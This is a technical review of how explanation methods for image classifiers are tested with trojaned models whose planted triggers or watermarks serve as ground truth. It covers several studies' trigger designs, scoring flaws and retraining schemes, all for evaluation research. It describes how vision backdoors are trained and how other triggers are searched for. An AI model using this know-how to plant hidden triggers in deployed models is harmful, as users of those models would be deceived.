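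The map of the opposite corner marks four pixels that the model ignores, yet it gets the same scores as the correct map. Yang and colleagues require a benchmark's measure to respond to differences between maps, a property they call metric sensitivity. None of the five measures would distinguish these two maps, because the mask treats both corners alike.

If the model uses a share $q$ of the pattern's pixels, a correct map has an intersection over union of $q$ with the full pattern. A score of 0.25 might therefore come from a correct map of a model that uses a quarter of the pattern, or from a poor map of a model that uses all of it.

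The result changes again if parts of the pattern are interchangeable. For example, the model might accept any one of the square's four corner blocks, as long as all four of that block's pixels are present.

- Occlusion of single pixels marks nothing, because three intact blocks always remain.
- A minimal sufficient set has four pixels, which make up one block.
- A complete set has seven, made up of one whole block to trigger the answer and one pixel from each of the other three, so that its removal breaks every block.
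- Shapley values divide the credit equally among all 16 pixels.

This time, the whole-square map is correct for Shapley values. The square looks the same in all of these cases, so the tester can't tell from the pattern's position which one applies.

### Seven methods and 36 trojaned models

The 2021 version of the paper by Lin and colleagues reports that six of the seven attribution methods tested failed to highlight the trigger completely. But a method should highlight the whole trigger only if the model uses all of it.

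The group planted triggers in 36 ImageNet models built on VGG-16, ResNet-50 and AlexNet. Eighteen models had one trigger each, a grey-scale square 20, 40 or 60 pixels wide, placed either in the bottom right corner or at random. The other 18 had eight triggers each, which differed in colour, shape or texture and each led to a different label. The group tested plain gradients, guided backpropagation, Grad-CAM, Guided Grad-CAM (the product of the previous two maps), occlusion, LIME and feature ablation, which covers predefined blocks of the image.

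For each stamped photograph, the group ran an edge detector on the attribution map and drew the smallest rectangle around the edges it found. They then computed three scores.

1. Intersection over union compares this box with the box around the trigger.
2. The recovering rate tests what the highlighted area does. The group replaced every pixel inside the detected box with the original photograph and recorded how often the model returned to the true label.
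3. The recovering difference is the share of the image that still differs from the original photograph after this repair.

The group introduced the recovering rate because a trojaned model may not rely on the whole trigger area. If the model uses one corner and the box covers only that corner, intersection over union is low but the recovering rate is high. The two scores differ widely in a few of their results.

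| Network and trigger | Method | Intersection over union | Recovering rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, 40-pixel square in the corner | Guided Grad-CAM | 0.80 | 0.98 |
| ResNet-50, 20-pixel square in the corner | Grad-CAM | 0.16 | 1.00 |
| VGG-16, eight shapes in the corner | LIME | 0.18 | 1.00 |
| VGG-16, 60-pixel square in the corner | Plain gradients | 0.27 | 0.24 |

A box much larger than the trigger can also produce a low overlap with a high recovering rate. The stamped photograph and the original are identical outside the trigger, so replacing extra pixels there changes nothing. A box around the entire image would restore the photograph perfectly. The recovering difference does not penalize an oversized box either, because it counts only the trigger pixels left uncovered.

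For Grad-CAM on ResNet-50, the group says the detected region covered the entire trigger. The overlap was 0.16, so the box must have been too large. If it contained all 400 trigger pixels, its total area was roughly 2,500 pixels.

This weakens the case for LIME, the only method the group credits with revealing the entire trigger. LIME had the best recovering rate in 14 of the 18 models with eight triggers. But on the six models whose triggers differed in shape, its intersection over union was only 0.13 to 0.18. Its recovering differences were low compared with the other methods', so its boxes probably covered the triggers along with much of the photograph. Some of these results may also rest on very few images. For randomly placed shapes, the seven recovering rates on VGG-16 are all multiples of 1/4 and the seven on ResNet-50 are all multiples of 1/7, which is what four and seven images would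 produce.

If a trigger had no removable part and nothing else in the image could stand in for it, replacing any of its pixels would stop the response, so every box that touched the trigger would succeed. The group found that some repairs failed even after removing most of the trigger, because the remaining pixels could still cause the false label. In one AlexNet example, this happened with a small trigger and a nearly perfect box. At least some of these triggers therefore contained removable parts, so their masks were not minimal. Sun and colleagues similarly report that a small part of the trigger caused the output in a trojaned face recognition network.

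The six methods may have failed, or the models may have used only part of each trigger. On VGG-16, plain gradients marked only areas around the edges of large squares, and replacing those areas often left the false label in place. The group takes this to mean that the marked areas were not relevant enough. But replacing part of a plain grey square leaves a smaller grey shape with new edges. A network that detects the trigger by its edges could respond to that shape too, in which case the map was correct to mark the edges. The recovering rate can detect parts that the model ignores, but it can't show which explanation is right when one part of the trigger can replace another.

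The test can penalise a map for a correct omission, and its use of boxes can also hide omissions. If a map marks only the four corners of a square, the smallest rectangle around the marks is the whole square, so the map gets a perfect overlap.

The group also found that the recovering difference grew with trigger size, and concluded that the methods are ineffective at detecting large triggers. But the formula itself would produce much of this growth, because it divides by the size of the image rather than the size of the trigger. A method that always leaves half of the trigger uncovered gets a value nine times as high for a 60-pixel square as for a 20-pixel square.

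Some maps are clearly wrong whichever part of the trigger the model uses. The map of the harvester photograph was bright on the hay and dark on the yellow square. The same hay appears in the clean photograph, which the model labels "harvester", so the hay cannot explain the change to "tench". If the model used only part of the square, a correct map could mark only that part, but it would still mark some of the square.

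### Thirteen methods and a green rectangle

Removable parts can also make a method look better than it is. In *Ground truth based comparison of saliency maps algorithms*, Szczepankiewicz, Popowicz and colleagues (2023) tested 13 methods on pictures of German traffic signs. Half of the pictures had a solid green rectangle in the bottom right corner, always the same size and in the same place, and the rest were unchanged. VGG-16, ResNet-50 and a much simpler convolutional network each learned to tell the two classes apart with over 99% accuracy.

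The score was the overlap of the $p$ brightest pixels, where $p$ is the number of pixels in the rectangle.

| Method | Simple network | VGG-16 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradients | 0.66 | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.58 | 0.87 | 0.86 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.64 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 0.79 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.66 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Fast-CAM | 0.59 | 0.49 | 0.65 |

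The published results for four other methods cannot be trusted. The values for Eigen-CAM, Eigen Grad-CAM, LayerCAM and Poly-CAM repeat those of SmoothGrad, Guided Grad-CAM, guided backpropagation and Grad-CAM to four decimal places on all three networks, almost certainly because of a copying error. The error also affects the paper's conclusion that Eigen Grad-CAM was one of the two winners. That conclusion is hard to reconcile with the paper's observation that the method sometimes produced reversed maps.

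The group's evaluation assumes that a single area decides the class. The high accuracy supports this, since the traffic signs do not predict whether a rectangle is present. But a network could reach the same accuracy using only a strip of green along one side, or the rectangle's top left corner. If it did, a map with a score of 0.87 would mark far more than the network used. This doubt makes high scores harder to trust here, whereas it might excuse low scores in the study by Lin and colleagues.

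Plain gradients directly measure how much the output responds to a small change in each pixel. On VGG-16, about 90% of the $p$ pixels with the largest gradients lay inside the rectangle, so the output was sensitive to most of its area. A map that highlights the whole rectangle is therefore reasonable for methods that measure sensitivity.

Pixels can all have the same gradient without any of them being necessary. Suppose a network averages the greenness of the rectangle and outputs "rectangle present" if at least half of its pixels are green. Every pixel has the same gradient, but any half of them is sufficient, so there are many minimal sufficient sets. A tool that looks for one such set would mark half of the rectangle and, apart from ties, score about 0.5.

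Overlap scores were lower on the simple network than on the larger ones, although it was just as accurate. Szczepankiewicz and colleagues suggest that the larger networks had the capacity to overtrain, and so concentrated more on the exact area of the rectangle. If the simple network used only part of the rectangle, some of the drop would come from methods correctly leaving out the unused part. The drop could also come from methods wrongly placing attribution outside the rectangle, and the overlap score does not separate the two.

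The group then enlarged the rectangle without retraining the simple network. Six methods, including plain gradients and Guided Grad-CAM, still marked the original, smaller area, while the other seven extended their marks towards the new outline. The methods split similarly when they moved the rectangle. The group concluded that the seven methods were biased by image content. That conclusion holds if the network responded only to green in the original position, as the group intended. But a convolutional network applies the same filters across the whole image, so it might respond to the extra green as well, in which case the larger marks would be correct. Deciding between these readings requires the network's output on the altered pictures as well as the maps.

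Their next dataset comes close to the OR rule. It has 481 cartoon characters. Heroes have white eyes, villains have yellow ones, and the hand-drawn masks cover the eyes. If both eyes are visible and the same colour, either one is enough to identify the class. The correct map for a network that checked only one eye would cover about half of the mask. The best average scores were 0.53 on two of the networks and 0.66 on VGG-16. A network may have used only one eye, but these scores aren't enough to tell.

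A third dataset, of real traffic lights, has a related problem. The task is to tell red from green, and the masks cover the glowing lamp, but a network could tell them apart from a few coloured pixels or from the upper lamp being dark. Because the edge of the glow is blurred, the group made up to four masks for each picture and used whichever gave the map its best score. This allows for uncertainty about where the glow ends, but the network may still need only part of the area inside any of the masks.

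In discussing a final experiment on ImageNet photographs, the group points out that a network might recognise a frog by its legs, so the mask of the whole frog may be wrong. The mask of the whole rectangle may be wrong for the same reason.

### How small can the pattern be?

One remedy is to make the pattern smaller, so that it has fewer unnecessary pixels. In a version of this, Sun and colleagues cut out a part of a red panda photograph that was enough for the label "red panda" and pasted it onto randomly chosen photographs. They kept 1,000 of the combined pictures that both VGG-16 and another network, MobileNet, labelled "red panda". They reason that the explanation must then lie among the pasted pixels.

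It could still occupy only some of them. Their tool, DeepCover, ranks pixels by hiding random parts of the image 2,000 times, then adds pixels from the top of the ranking until the original answer returns. They acknowledge that a pixel added early may become unnecessary once others are added, so the resulting set can contain removable pixels. A part that is minimal in one photograph also may not be minimal in another.

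DeepCover found the panda with an intersection over union of at least 0.5 in 76.7% of the pictures. Extremal and RISE, which also hide parts of the image, did so in 70.7% and 55.8%, and Grad-CAM did so in none. DeepCover may have had an advantage because a pattern cut to be a sufficient set suits tools that look for such sets. Grad-CAM has a different handicap, which gets worse as patterns shrink.

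On an image of 224 by 224 pixels, Grad-CAM's grid for a ResNet-50 has only 7 by 7 cells, each representing a square 32 pixels wide. Suppose the pattern measures 16 by 16 pixels and lies entirely inside one cell. The best that a map can do by marking whole cells is to mark that one, which gives

$$\text{IoU} = \frac{16 \times 16}{32 \times 32} = 0.25$$

Grad-CAM can get no more than this, even if it has identified the right cell and the model needs every pixel of the pattern. A pattern placed at random fits inside a single cell about 32% of the time. If the pattern is centred on the point where four cells meet, marking all four gives an overlap of 0.06.

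The 20-pixel trigger in the corner has a slightly higher limit of 400/1024 = 0.39. Grad-CAM scored 0.16 on ResNet-50, well below this limit, so cell size explains only part of the loss. Smoothing, which spreads a bright cell into its neighbours, and drawing a box may have contributed to the rest.

The limit applies to maps that mark whole cells. Software usually stretches the grid smoothly, which creates a peak in the middle of a bright cell. The 256 brightest pixels then form a small area around that peak, which would cover most of a 16-by-16 pattern in the middle of the cell. The overlap would be much lower if the pattern were in a corner of the cell, even though the map identified the right cell in both cases.

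Occlusion also has limited resolution, and minimality limits it further. If the model needs every pixel of the pattern, a patch that covers even one of them changes the answer. A 15×15 patch overlaps a 16×16 pattern at 30 consecutive positions along each axis. If the method assigns each result to the patch's central pixel, the map shows a bright 30×30 square, and its intersection over union with the pattern is 256/900 = 0.28.

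Larger patterns reduce these losses but do not remove them. A patch of 64 by 64 pixels, the size that Casper's group used, touches nine grid cells unless one of its sides lines up with the grid. Marking all nine gives an overlap of 0.44. A larger patch also contains more pixels that the network can ignore. The noise and colour changes in the group's patches may have made the networks less likely to depend on any single pixel.

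A tester can make it harder for a network to rely on only part of a large pattern by building the pattern from several distinct blocks and adding incomplete copies to the training set with their true labels. To classify these copies correctly, the network must respond to the combination of blocks, as under the AND rule. If the pattern has four blocks, each 32 pixels wide and aligned with the grid, a coarse map could in principle mark every block exactly. But the network might still recognise each block from a few of its pixels, so the mask would cover the blocks the network needs but could include pixels it doesn't need within each one.

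## How can one check what the trained model responds to?

Uniqueness and minimality depend on the trained model and its images as well as on the pattern. Two networks trained on the same stamped pictures from different starting weights may use different parts of the pattern. The tester therefore has to stamp altered versions of the pattern onto photographs and record how each model responds.

In *AttributionLab*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) trained a network on just two images, one per class. One image had a rectangle in the centre and a smaller rectangle near the top left edge. The other had a circle in the centre and another near the bottom right edge. The network classified both images correctly. When the group tested the central and edge shapes separately, the network got both edge images right but only one of the two central ones, which is no better than guessing. A reference mask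 covering both shapes would therefore have been wrong for this network, despite its perfect accuracy. With only two training images, learning one shape from each was enough to classify them, so the example shows that the problem can occur but not how common it is.

### Six kinds of test

The same idea works for a trojaned model. Suppose the pattern is a square of four blocks (yellow, red, blue and white), each 20 by 20 pixels, and the false label is "tench". The tester takes 1,000 photographs that don't show a tench and measures the response rate, the share of them that the model labels "tench". Wherever the tester leaves out a block, the original photograph shows through. The numbers in this table are invented.

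| Test | What the tester stamps | Response rate (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| Full pattern | All four blocks | 99% |
| No pattern | Nothing | 0.2% |
| Each part alone | Only yellow, red, blue or white | 1%, 2%, 1%, 0.3% |
| Pattern less each part | All but yellow, red, blue or white | 3%, 4%, 2%, 96% |
| Look-alikes | A plain yellow square; the four blocks in another order | 1%; 58% |
| Moved or recoloured copies | The pattern 60 pixels away; the pattern in paler colours | 97%; 91% |

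Without the white block, the response rate is still 96%, so the block makes a difference on only about 3 photographs in 100. On most of the others, a correct map could leave the block out, but that map's intersection over union with the full mask would be at most 0.75.

Removing one block at a time is not enough, because two interchangeable blocks would both look redundant. Only tests with a single block present would show that the model uses them.

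The result for the rearranged blocks means that this model has learned the colours better than their order. This does no harm if the test photographs contain no rearranged blocks, but a tester who adds distractors must not include such blocks among them.

The moved copies show where a look-alike could affect the model. This model responds to the pattern in a new position, so a look-alike anywhere in the photograph could trigger it. Other models may respond only at the original position. *Rethinking the Trigger of Backdoor Attack* (Li, Zhai and colleagues, 2020) found that backdoors trained with a fixed trigger can fail when its appearance or location changes, so the tester can't assume that a model will respond to a moved or recoloured copy.

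No list of the trigger's look-alikes can cover every pattern the model responds to. Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026) argue in *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* that training a backdoor inevitably makes the model respond to other patterns too, including some that look quite different from the trigger.

The tester should also record the score for "tench", because a block can raise that score without changing the model's answer. In that case, highlighting the block would be correct for a method that explains the score.

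### Two repairs

The quicker repair is to shrink the pattern, which requires no training. The tester stops stamping the white block, removes it from the mask and repeats the tests on the remaining three blocks. The repair also works if any three of the four blocks are enough, because all three remaining blocks are then necessary.

The white block would have to be removed from the picture as well as the mask. If it stayed in the picture and still raised the score a little, the new mask would count accurate attribution to it as an error.

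Shrinking the pattern has drawbacks, though. The three-block pictures differ from the stamped pictures in the training set, and the response rate is 96% instead of 99%. A smaller pattern is also harder for coarse methods such as Grad-CAM to mark accurately, and shrinking it doesn't solve the problem of look-alikes.

The other repair is to retrain the model with incomplete copies of the pattern, as suggested earlier for large patterns, and with look-alikes. The tester labels all these pictures "pattern absent", which for a trojaned model means giving them their true labels. For the square, the tester would add pictures with each set of three of its four blocks and pictures with all four in the wrong order.

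This keeps the pattern large, but it requires another round of training and a new set of tests. The model may still learn a shortcut that the added pictures don't rule out. The extra task can also lower accuracy on ordinary photographs. A model trained to reject every damaged copy of a pattern is also less like an ordinary classifier, which usually recognises an object even when part of it is hidden.

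### Why the check is never complete

A pattern with $n$ parts has $2^n$ subsets, counting the empty set and the full pattern. Four blocks have 16 subsets, which are easy to test. Sixteen blocks have 65,536, and the 400 pixels of a 20-by-20 square have about $2.6 \times 10^{120}$.

Suppose adding more of the pattern never turns the response off. Every proper part of a pattern with $n$ blocks is contained in one of the $n$ copies with one block missing. If the model responds to none of those copies, it also doesn't respond to any smaller part, so $n$ tests are enough instead of $2^n$.

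Real networks don't always behave this way. The photograph labeled "ladybug", for example, became "eft" when more of it was visible. So the tester should also try smaller fragments at random. If none of 300 random fragments triggers the model, the tester can be 95% confident that no more than about 1% of all fragments do, though for 16 blocks that could still be more than 600 fragments.

When the pattern has parts the model doesn't need, greedy removal can find a smaller pattern. The tester tries removing each block in turn and leaves it out if the response rate stays above a chosen level, such as 95%. The tester repeats this until no remaining block can be removed. For 16 blocks, this takes at most 136 tests.

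The resulting pattern still triggers the model, but removing any single block would stop the response. If the shortcut's assumption doesn't hold, removing two blocks together might still leave the response intact. The pattern also need not be the smallest one that triggers the model, or the only one. Suppose the model responds to yellow alone, or to red and blue together. If the tester tries removing yellow first, the process ends with red and blue, but if the tester tries removing red first, it ends with yellow.

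Minimality down to single pixels is usually out of reach anyway, because training favours a wide safety margin. Suppose "harvester" leads "tench" by 10 points on a clean photograph, "tench" leads by 10 on the stamped one, and each of the pattern's 400 pixels contributes equally. The pattern then adds 20 points in total, and the tester can remove almost half of it before the answer changes. In general, if the clean photograph favours the true class by $b$ and the stamped one favours "tench" by $m$, the removable share is

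$$\frac{m}{b + m}$$

Every pixel in this example would be necessary only if the lead on the stamped photograph were at most about 0.025 points, which would give "tench" a probability of about 51%. Ordinary training rewards higher confidence, so it keeps widening the lead and makes more of the pattern redundant.

A network could in principle respond strongly to all 400 pixels and not at all to 399 of them. But it would need suitable training pictures to learn this, and slight noise or image compression could then turn off the response.

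*TrojanZoo* (2020), a comparison of backdoor attacks, found that most of the attacks succeeded about as often with a single-pixel trigger as with larger ones. A single-pixel pattern cannot be made any smaller, but a similar pixel could easily occur in an ordinary photograph, and a coarse map is very unlikely to mark it exactly.

So a tester should state the tolerance and the size of the parts. For example, these tests can support the claim that the model responds to at least 99% of full patterns and to at most 5% of those missing any 20-by-20 block, but not the claim that the pattern has no removable pixel.

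### Training the model to ignore other marks

Ya, Li and colleagues (2024) argue in *Towards Faithful XAI Evaluation via Generalization-Limited Backdoor Watermark* that trojaned models respond to many marks unlike the original trigger, which they call trigger generalization. They retrain models not to respond to these other marks.

Before changing the models, they corrected the scoring used by Lin and colleagues. They took absolute values for all the gradient methods instead of only some. They also selected as many of the brightest pixels as the trigger contains, instead of using a fixed threshold, and compared those pixels directly with the trigger instead of drawing a box around them. With these corrections, LIME's average rank among seven methods on CIFAR-10 rose from 6.25 to 1. For a trigger that was a white 3-by-3-pixel square in the corner, LIME's intersection over union rose from 0.002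 to 0.979.

The group searched for other marks 1,000 times per model with Neural Cleanse, a backdoor-defence tool that looks for a small pattern that makes a model give a chosen answer on most images. Many of the patterns it found were far from the original trigger but produced the false label even more strongly. When the group used some of these patterns as triggers in the attribution test, LIME no longer clearly outperformed the other methods. The group takes this as evidence that the test is unreliable, but the new patterns may also have been harder to mark or may have contained redundant pixels.

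Their training method alternates between two steps.

1. Search for the small pattern that best triggers the false label while covering almost none of the original trigger's position.
2. Update the network on clean images with their true labels, images with the original trigger and the false label, and images with the new pattern and their true labels.

With equal weights, the loss for one image is

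$$L(f(x), y) + L(f(x_t), y_t) + L(f(x_{t'}), y)$$

Here $x_t$ is the image with the original trigger, $x_{t'}$ is the image with the pattern from the search, $y$ is the true label and $y_t$ is the false one. Each search takes 15 passes through the data, and the group repeats it if the result is too weak, too large or too close to the original trigger. The group trained its ordinary CIFAR-10 models for 200 rounds, so one search per round would add at least 3,000 passes.

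The table shows the results for the white square on CIFAR-10 and on GTSRB, a set of German traffic signs.

| | CIFAR-10, ordinary | CIFAR-10, new method | GTSRB, ordinary | GTSRB, new method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on clean images | 91.7% | 78.3% | 97.6% | 93.9% |
| Response to the original trigger | 97.4% | 93.7% | 94.5% | 90.2% |
| Working patterns from 1,000 searches | 1,000 | 63 | 1,000 | 428 |
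| Share of those close to the original | 42% | 100% | 87% | 100% |

Fewer patterns worked on the new models, which suggests that these models respond to fewer other marks. Two other search tools gave broadly similar results, although on CIFAR-10 they found only 12 and 6 working patterns. The comparison is imperfect because the group tuned each search to its model. For Neural Cleanse on CIFAR-10, the penalty on large patterns was more than 1,000 times as strong for the new model as for the ordinary one, which could make distant patterns harder to find.

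The method does much less to ensure minimality. The group points out that a model may learn only part of the trigger, but their search allows a pattern to overlap the original by at most 5% of its area, which is less than half a pixel for a nine-pixel square. The method therefore never trains the model to reject fragments of the trigger.

The evaluation wouldn't reveal this problem either. A pattern counts as close to the original if their intersection over union is above 0.3 on CIFAR-10 or 0.18 on GTSRB. Three of the square's nine pixels would be enough on CIFAR-10, with a score of 0.33, and two would be enough on GTSRB, with a score of 0.22. A model that needed only those pixels could therefore get 100% in the last row of the table.

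It is also unclear how much harm the distant patterns did. The search finds the most effective mark it can, but uniqueness only requires that no such mark appear in the test photographs. Ya and colleagues acknowledge that some of the patterns may have nothing to do with the trigger, since ordinary networks also respond to patterns that nobody planted. They say that the two kinds may be impossible to tell apart, and that accuracy falls because the network is trained against both.

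They argue that the lost accuracy doesn't matter, because the test uses stamped images and nobody will deploy the models. That is reasonable if the only question is whether the model responds to the trigger. But a CIFAR-10 model that has lost 13 percentage points of accuracy is also less like the classifiers people want to explain.

The new models hardly changed the ranking. With the corrected scoring, LIME, occlusion and feature ablation were already the top three methods on both datasets, and they stayed in that order. Correcting the scoring had a much larger effect than training new models.

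Ten people who graded maps of ten traffic-sign images produced the same ranking. This only weakly supports the method, because they may have favoured maps that highlighted the white square without knowing which part the model used.

Retraining with look-alikes may do little if most of them are too weak to trigger the model. An earlier version of the method penalised patterns according to their distance from the trigger. It failed on CIFAR-10, where none of the working patterns that Neural Cleanse then found were close to the original. The group explains that most of the patterns used in training had not triggered the model to begin with, so training it to reject them had little effect.

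### Restoring the pixels that a map highlights

Yang and colleagues leave the trojaned model as it is and change the scoring. They say that a benchmark should meet four criteria:

1. It uses the same model throughout.
2. Its test images are like those the model was trained on.
3. It has a right answer that the tester can verify.
4. Its measure responds to differences between maps.

They find the test of Lin and colleagues weak on the last two, and give their own benchmark, BackX, 3.5 points out of 4.

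BackX replaces the brightest $k$ per cent of pixels on the map with the same pixels from the clean photograph. If $\tilde{x}$ is the stamped image, $x$ the clean one and $S$ a mask that is 1 on the chosen pixels, the restored image is

$$\hat{x} = (1 - S)\cdot\tilde{x} + S\cdot x$$

If the map highlights what the model responds to, the false label should disappear. The recovering rate of Lin and colleagues is similar, but BackX selects individual pixels instead of a box. When $k$ equals the trigger's size, each pixel selected outside the trigger leaves one trigger pixel in place, so a map that highlights too much scores lower.

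BackX records how often the false label remains, what share of the trigger the map has found, and how much the two class scores change. Suppose the stamp raises the "tench" score from 2 to 12 and lowers the "harvester" score from 11 to 5. After the repair, the scores are 4 and 8. The repair has removed 80% of the rise in "tench" and restored half of the fall in "harvester". BackX squares these shares and adds them, giving $0.8^2 + 0.5^2 = 0.89$ out of a possible 2. Including both classes guards against methods that find pixels whose repair lowers the "tench" score without restoring the "harvester" score.

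Like the recovering rate, this approach doesn't penalise a map for leaving out parts of the pattern that the model ignores.

Like the recovering rate, it is also weak when the pattern is minimal, because any map that touches the trigger passes. BackX came close to this problem with a set of faint triggers that differed from image to image. Yang and colleagues left ImageNet out of that test because random maps could easily undo the triggers. A pattern that is ideal for comparing maps with a mask can therefore work poorly for testing restoration.

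The trojaned models in BackX remain realistic because they lose little accuracy. On ImageNet, a ResNet-34 without a trojan was 72.4% accurate, and versions with watermark triggers of varying visibility were 71.3% to 71.7% accurate. Those versions gave the false label on at least 98.7% of pictures stamped with the watermark, while the model without a trojan almost never did. These false-label rates cover only the effect of the whole watermark.

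The restored images are less realistic, because the model was not trained on pictures with scattered pieces of a watermark. Yang and colleagues argue that any disturbance should be small, because each restored image lies between a clean and a stamped image, and the model is familiar with both. They acknowledge that some disturbance remains. Measuring the share of the trigger that a map finds avoids the problem, since it requires no restored image, but they consider it less sensitive.

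In their main comparison of nine methods, gradients, integrated gradients and their variants generally did better than class activation maps. The benchmark excludes LIME, SHAP and occlusion, which the group considers unreliable and slow. Ya and colleagues ranked LIME and occlusion first and second, so neither study's results can confirm the other's top methods, but Grad-CAM did poorly in both.

### Setting the weights by hand

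Zhang and colleagues argue that training cannot guarantee that a network learns the intended rule, because many equally accurate networks may use different information. They therefore choose the weights themselves instead of training the network.

Their main network names the most common colour in an image, not counting the background. It consists of simple units, each of which applies the function $\text{ReLU}(x) = \max(x, 0)$. Two layers of these can test whether a whole number $x$ is greater than $i$:

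$$I_{>i}(x) = \text{ReLU}\big(\text{ReLU}(x - i) - \text{ReLU}(x - i - 1)\big)$$

The result is 1 if $x$ is greater than $i$ and 0 otherwise. Subtracting two such tests gives a detector for a single number:

$$I_N(x) = \text{ReLU}\big(I_{>N-1}(x) - I_{>N}(x)\big)$$

For $N = 5$, an input of 5 passes the test "greater than 4" but not "greater than 5", so the output is 1. An input of 6 passes both and an input of 4 passes neither, so the output is 0. A pixel's colour consists of three whole numbers for red, green and blue, and the network detects a target colour by combining three detectors:

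$$C(r, g, b) = \text{ReLU}\big(I_R(r) + I_G(g) + I_B(b) - 2\big)$$

This is 1 only if all three numbers match. Later layers count the matching pixels for each colour and select the colour with the highest count. One version of the network has 17 layers and 675,033 parameters, about half as many as ResNet-8, a small standard network.

Every pixel of a target colour adds 1 to that colour's score, so the tester knows the right attribution without testing any fragments. Removing any of these pixels changes the score, but it doesn't always change the answer. If an image has 300 orange pixels and 200 blue ones, any 201 of the orange pixels are enough to keep the answer "orange". The mask is therefore a fair reference for methods that explain the score, but not for those that look for a minimal set of pixels sufficient for the answer.

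The group compared maps with the mask using the F1 score, which combines the share of attribution inside the mask with the share of the mask that the map covers. The pass mark was 0.5. A method that passes has been shown to work only on this network, but one failure is enough to show that a method isn't reliable on every network of this kind.

Whether a method passed often depended on its settings. Integrated gradients failed with a black reference image but passed when the reference was the true background, a very dark grey. Occlusion also needed the right background colour to pass. LIME failed with one way of dividing the image into regions and passed with two others. This may help explain its near-perfect scores in the study by Ya and colleagues, where a plain white square could easily have formed its own region. DeepSHAP, a fast approximation of Shapley values, found the right pixels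 but often got their signs wrong.

The group also used the network to check deletion and insertion tests. In one version, any colour outside the design activated extra channels with random connections to the rest of the network, to imitate the erratic behaviour of trained networks on unfamiliar images. The group then compared each test's ranking of methods with the ranking from the known answer, using a correlation that is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones.

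| Test | Without erratic behaviour | With erratic behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Insertion | 0.42 | 0.02 |
| Deletion | 0.61 | 0.47 |
| Sensitivity-N, which removes random sets of pixels | 0.81 | 0.65 |

The insertion test became almost useless, and it wasn't very accurate even without the erratic behaviour.

However, the network that provides this certainty is unlike any that people train. Its colour detectors are all-or-nothing. If the target is an orange with a blue value of 0, the network ignores a pixel with a blue value of 1, whereas a trained network would normally treat the two colours almost alike. The network also only counts colours and doesn't have to recognise shapes or objects. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that it does not fully resemble a trained network, and suggest designing others that come closer.

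## What does a good score on a planted pattern show about ordinary images?

People want attribution maps for ordinary classifiers applied to ordinary photographs, not for networks whose weights they set by hand or that they trained to spot a yellow square. A planted-pattern test helps them only if a method that works on the pattern also works on photographs, and there are two reasons to doubt that. First, a planted pattern is conspicuous, so a method that marks whatever stands out may score well without revealing anything about the model. Second, an ideal pattern has no redundant parts, while the evidence in a photograph is often spread out and repeated.

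### A watermark that the model has no use for

A unique mark makes the problem of conspicuousness worse, because a mark that resembles nothing else in the image tends to stand out. Tests that use natural objects have the same problem. *From Heatmaps to Structured Explanations of Image Classifiers* (Li, 2021) describes a method that scored well at locating objects but proved unreliable. Methods of that kind tend to follow strong edges whether or not the classification depends on them, and the strongest edges in a photograph usually belong to the object.

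*Feature salience*, a February 2026 study by Haufe's group, tested for this by showing the same watermark to networks that had learned different things about it. The group took 4,800 photographs of cats and 4,800 of dogs, each 128 by 128 pixels, and made three versions of the collection.

- In the confounded version, 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats had a pale, translucent logo with a line of text.
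- In the balanced version, half of the dogs and half of the cats had it, so it carried no information about the class.
- In the last version, no photograph had it.

For each version, the group trained small convolutional networks on five random splits of the data, with five sets of starting weights per split. They used the area under the ROC curve to measure how well the networks separated dogs from cats. The confounded networks scored 0.92 on test photographs with the same mix of watermarks as their training data, 0.79 when the watermarks were balanced and 0.86 when there were none, so they had clearly come to rely on the watermark. The balanced networks scored about 0.89 on all three test sets.

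The group then made a stamped and an unstamped copy of every test photograph and applied five attribution methods. These were integrated gradients, Gradient SHAP (a gradient-based estimate of Shapley values), two versions of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) and deconvolution, a relative of guided backpropagation. They scored each map by the relative importance of the watermark:

$$\text{RIW} = \frac{\frac{1}{|W|}\sum_{i \in W} |s_i|}{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i} |s_i|}$$

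Here $W$ is the set of 1,983 pixels that the watermark covers, about 12% of the image. A value of 2 means a watermark pixel gets twice as much attribution as the average pixel. The table gives the values for stamped photographs, averaged over cats and dogs.

| Map | Confounded networks | Balanced networks | Networks trained without watermarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deconvolution | 1.37 | 1.29 | 1.77 |
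| Integrated gradients | 1.85 | 1.68 | 2.38 |
| Gradient SHAP | 1.83 | 1.67 | 2.32 |
| LRP-ε | 1.91 | 1.71 | 2.25 |
| LRP-αβ | 2.03 | 1.70 | 3.03 |
| Laplace filter (edges only) | 1.69 | 1.69 | 1.69 |

On the unstamped copies, the five methods assigned values between about 1.0 and 1.2 to the same pixels. A visible watermark therefore received extra attribution in every case, even when it didn't help the network. Attribution to the watermark was only 7% to 19% higher for networks that had learned to use it than for the balanced ones. The Laplace filter, which doesn't use a network, scored about the same as four of the five methods did on the balanced networks.

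The group also calculated how much of the variation in these scores each factor explained. Among the confounded and balanced networks, the presence of a watermark in the test photograph explained 61% to 70%, and the type of training explained 2% to 3%. Training's share is low partly because the calculation pools photographs with and without the watermark, and the difference between them accounts for most of the variation. Training would still explain only about 5% to 10% of the variation that remains after removing that difference.

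In another experiment, the group reversed the colour encoding so that 0 meant white and 1 meant black. The photographs looked the same, and networks trained on them were about as accurate as before. But Gradient SHAP and LRP-ε now gave the watermarked area less attribution than the same area without a watermark, and so did integrated gradients on the confounded and balanced networks.

For integrated gradients, the reversal occurs because the integral is multiplied by the pixel's distance from the reference image. The reference is usually all zeros, which is black in one encoding and white in the other, so a pale watermark is far from the reference in the first encoding and close to it in the second. The method responded largely to the numerical value of the pixels, and the group draws a similar conclusion about most of the methods.

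The group found much the same with 30,000 photographs of animals and vehicles, where overall lightness was the clue. Most methods gave the lightness channel more attribution in bright pictures and less in dark ones, whether or not lightness predicted the class. The exception was deconvolution, which responded to changes in lightness only in networks for which lightness was informative.

### Did the networks ignore the watermark?

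The group concludes that the attributions are largely independent of the model. This goes further than the evidence, because a network can respond to a watermark that doesn't help it. The networks trained without watermarks probably did respond to them. They scored 0.90 on plain photographs, 0.87 when half of each class had a watermark and 0.85 when most of the watermarks were on dogs. The scores would have been equal if the watermark had not affected the output. The lowest score suggests that the watermark pushed the output towards "cat". If so, a map that marked the watermark was correct.

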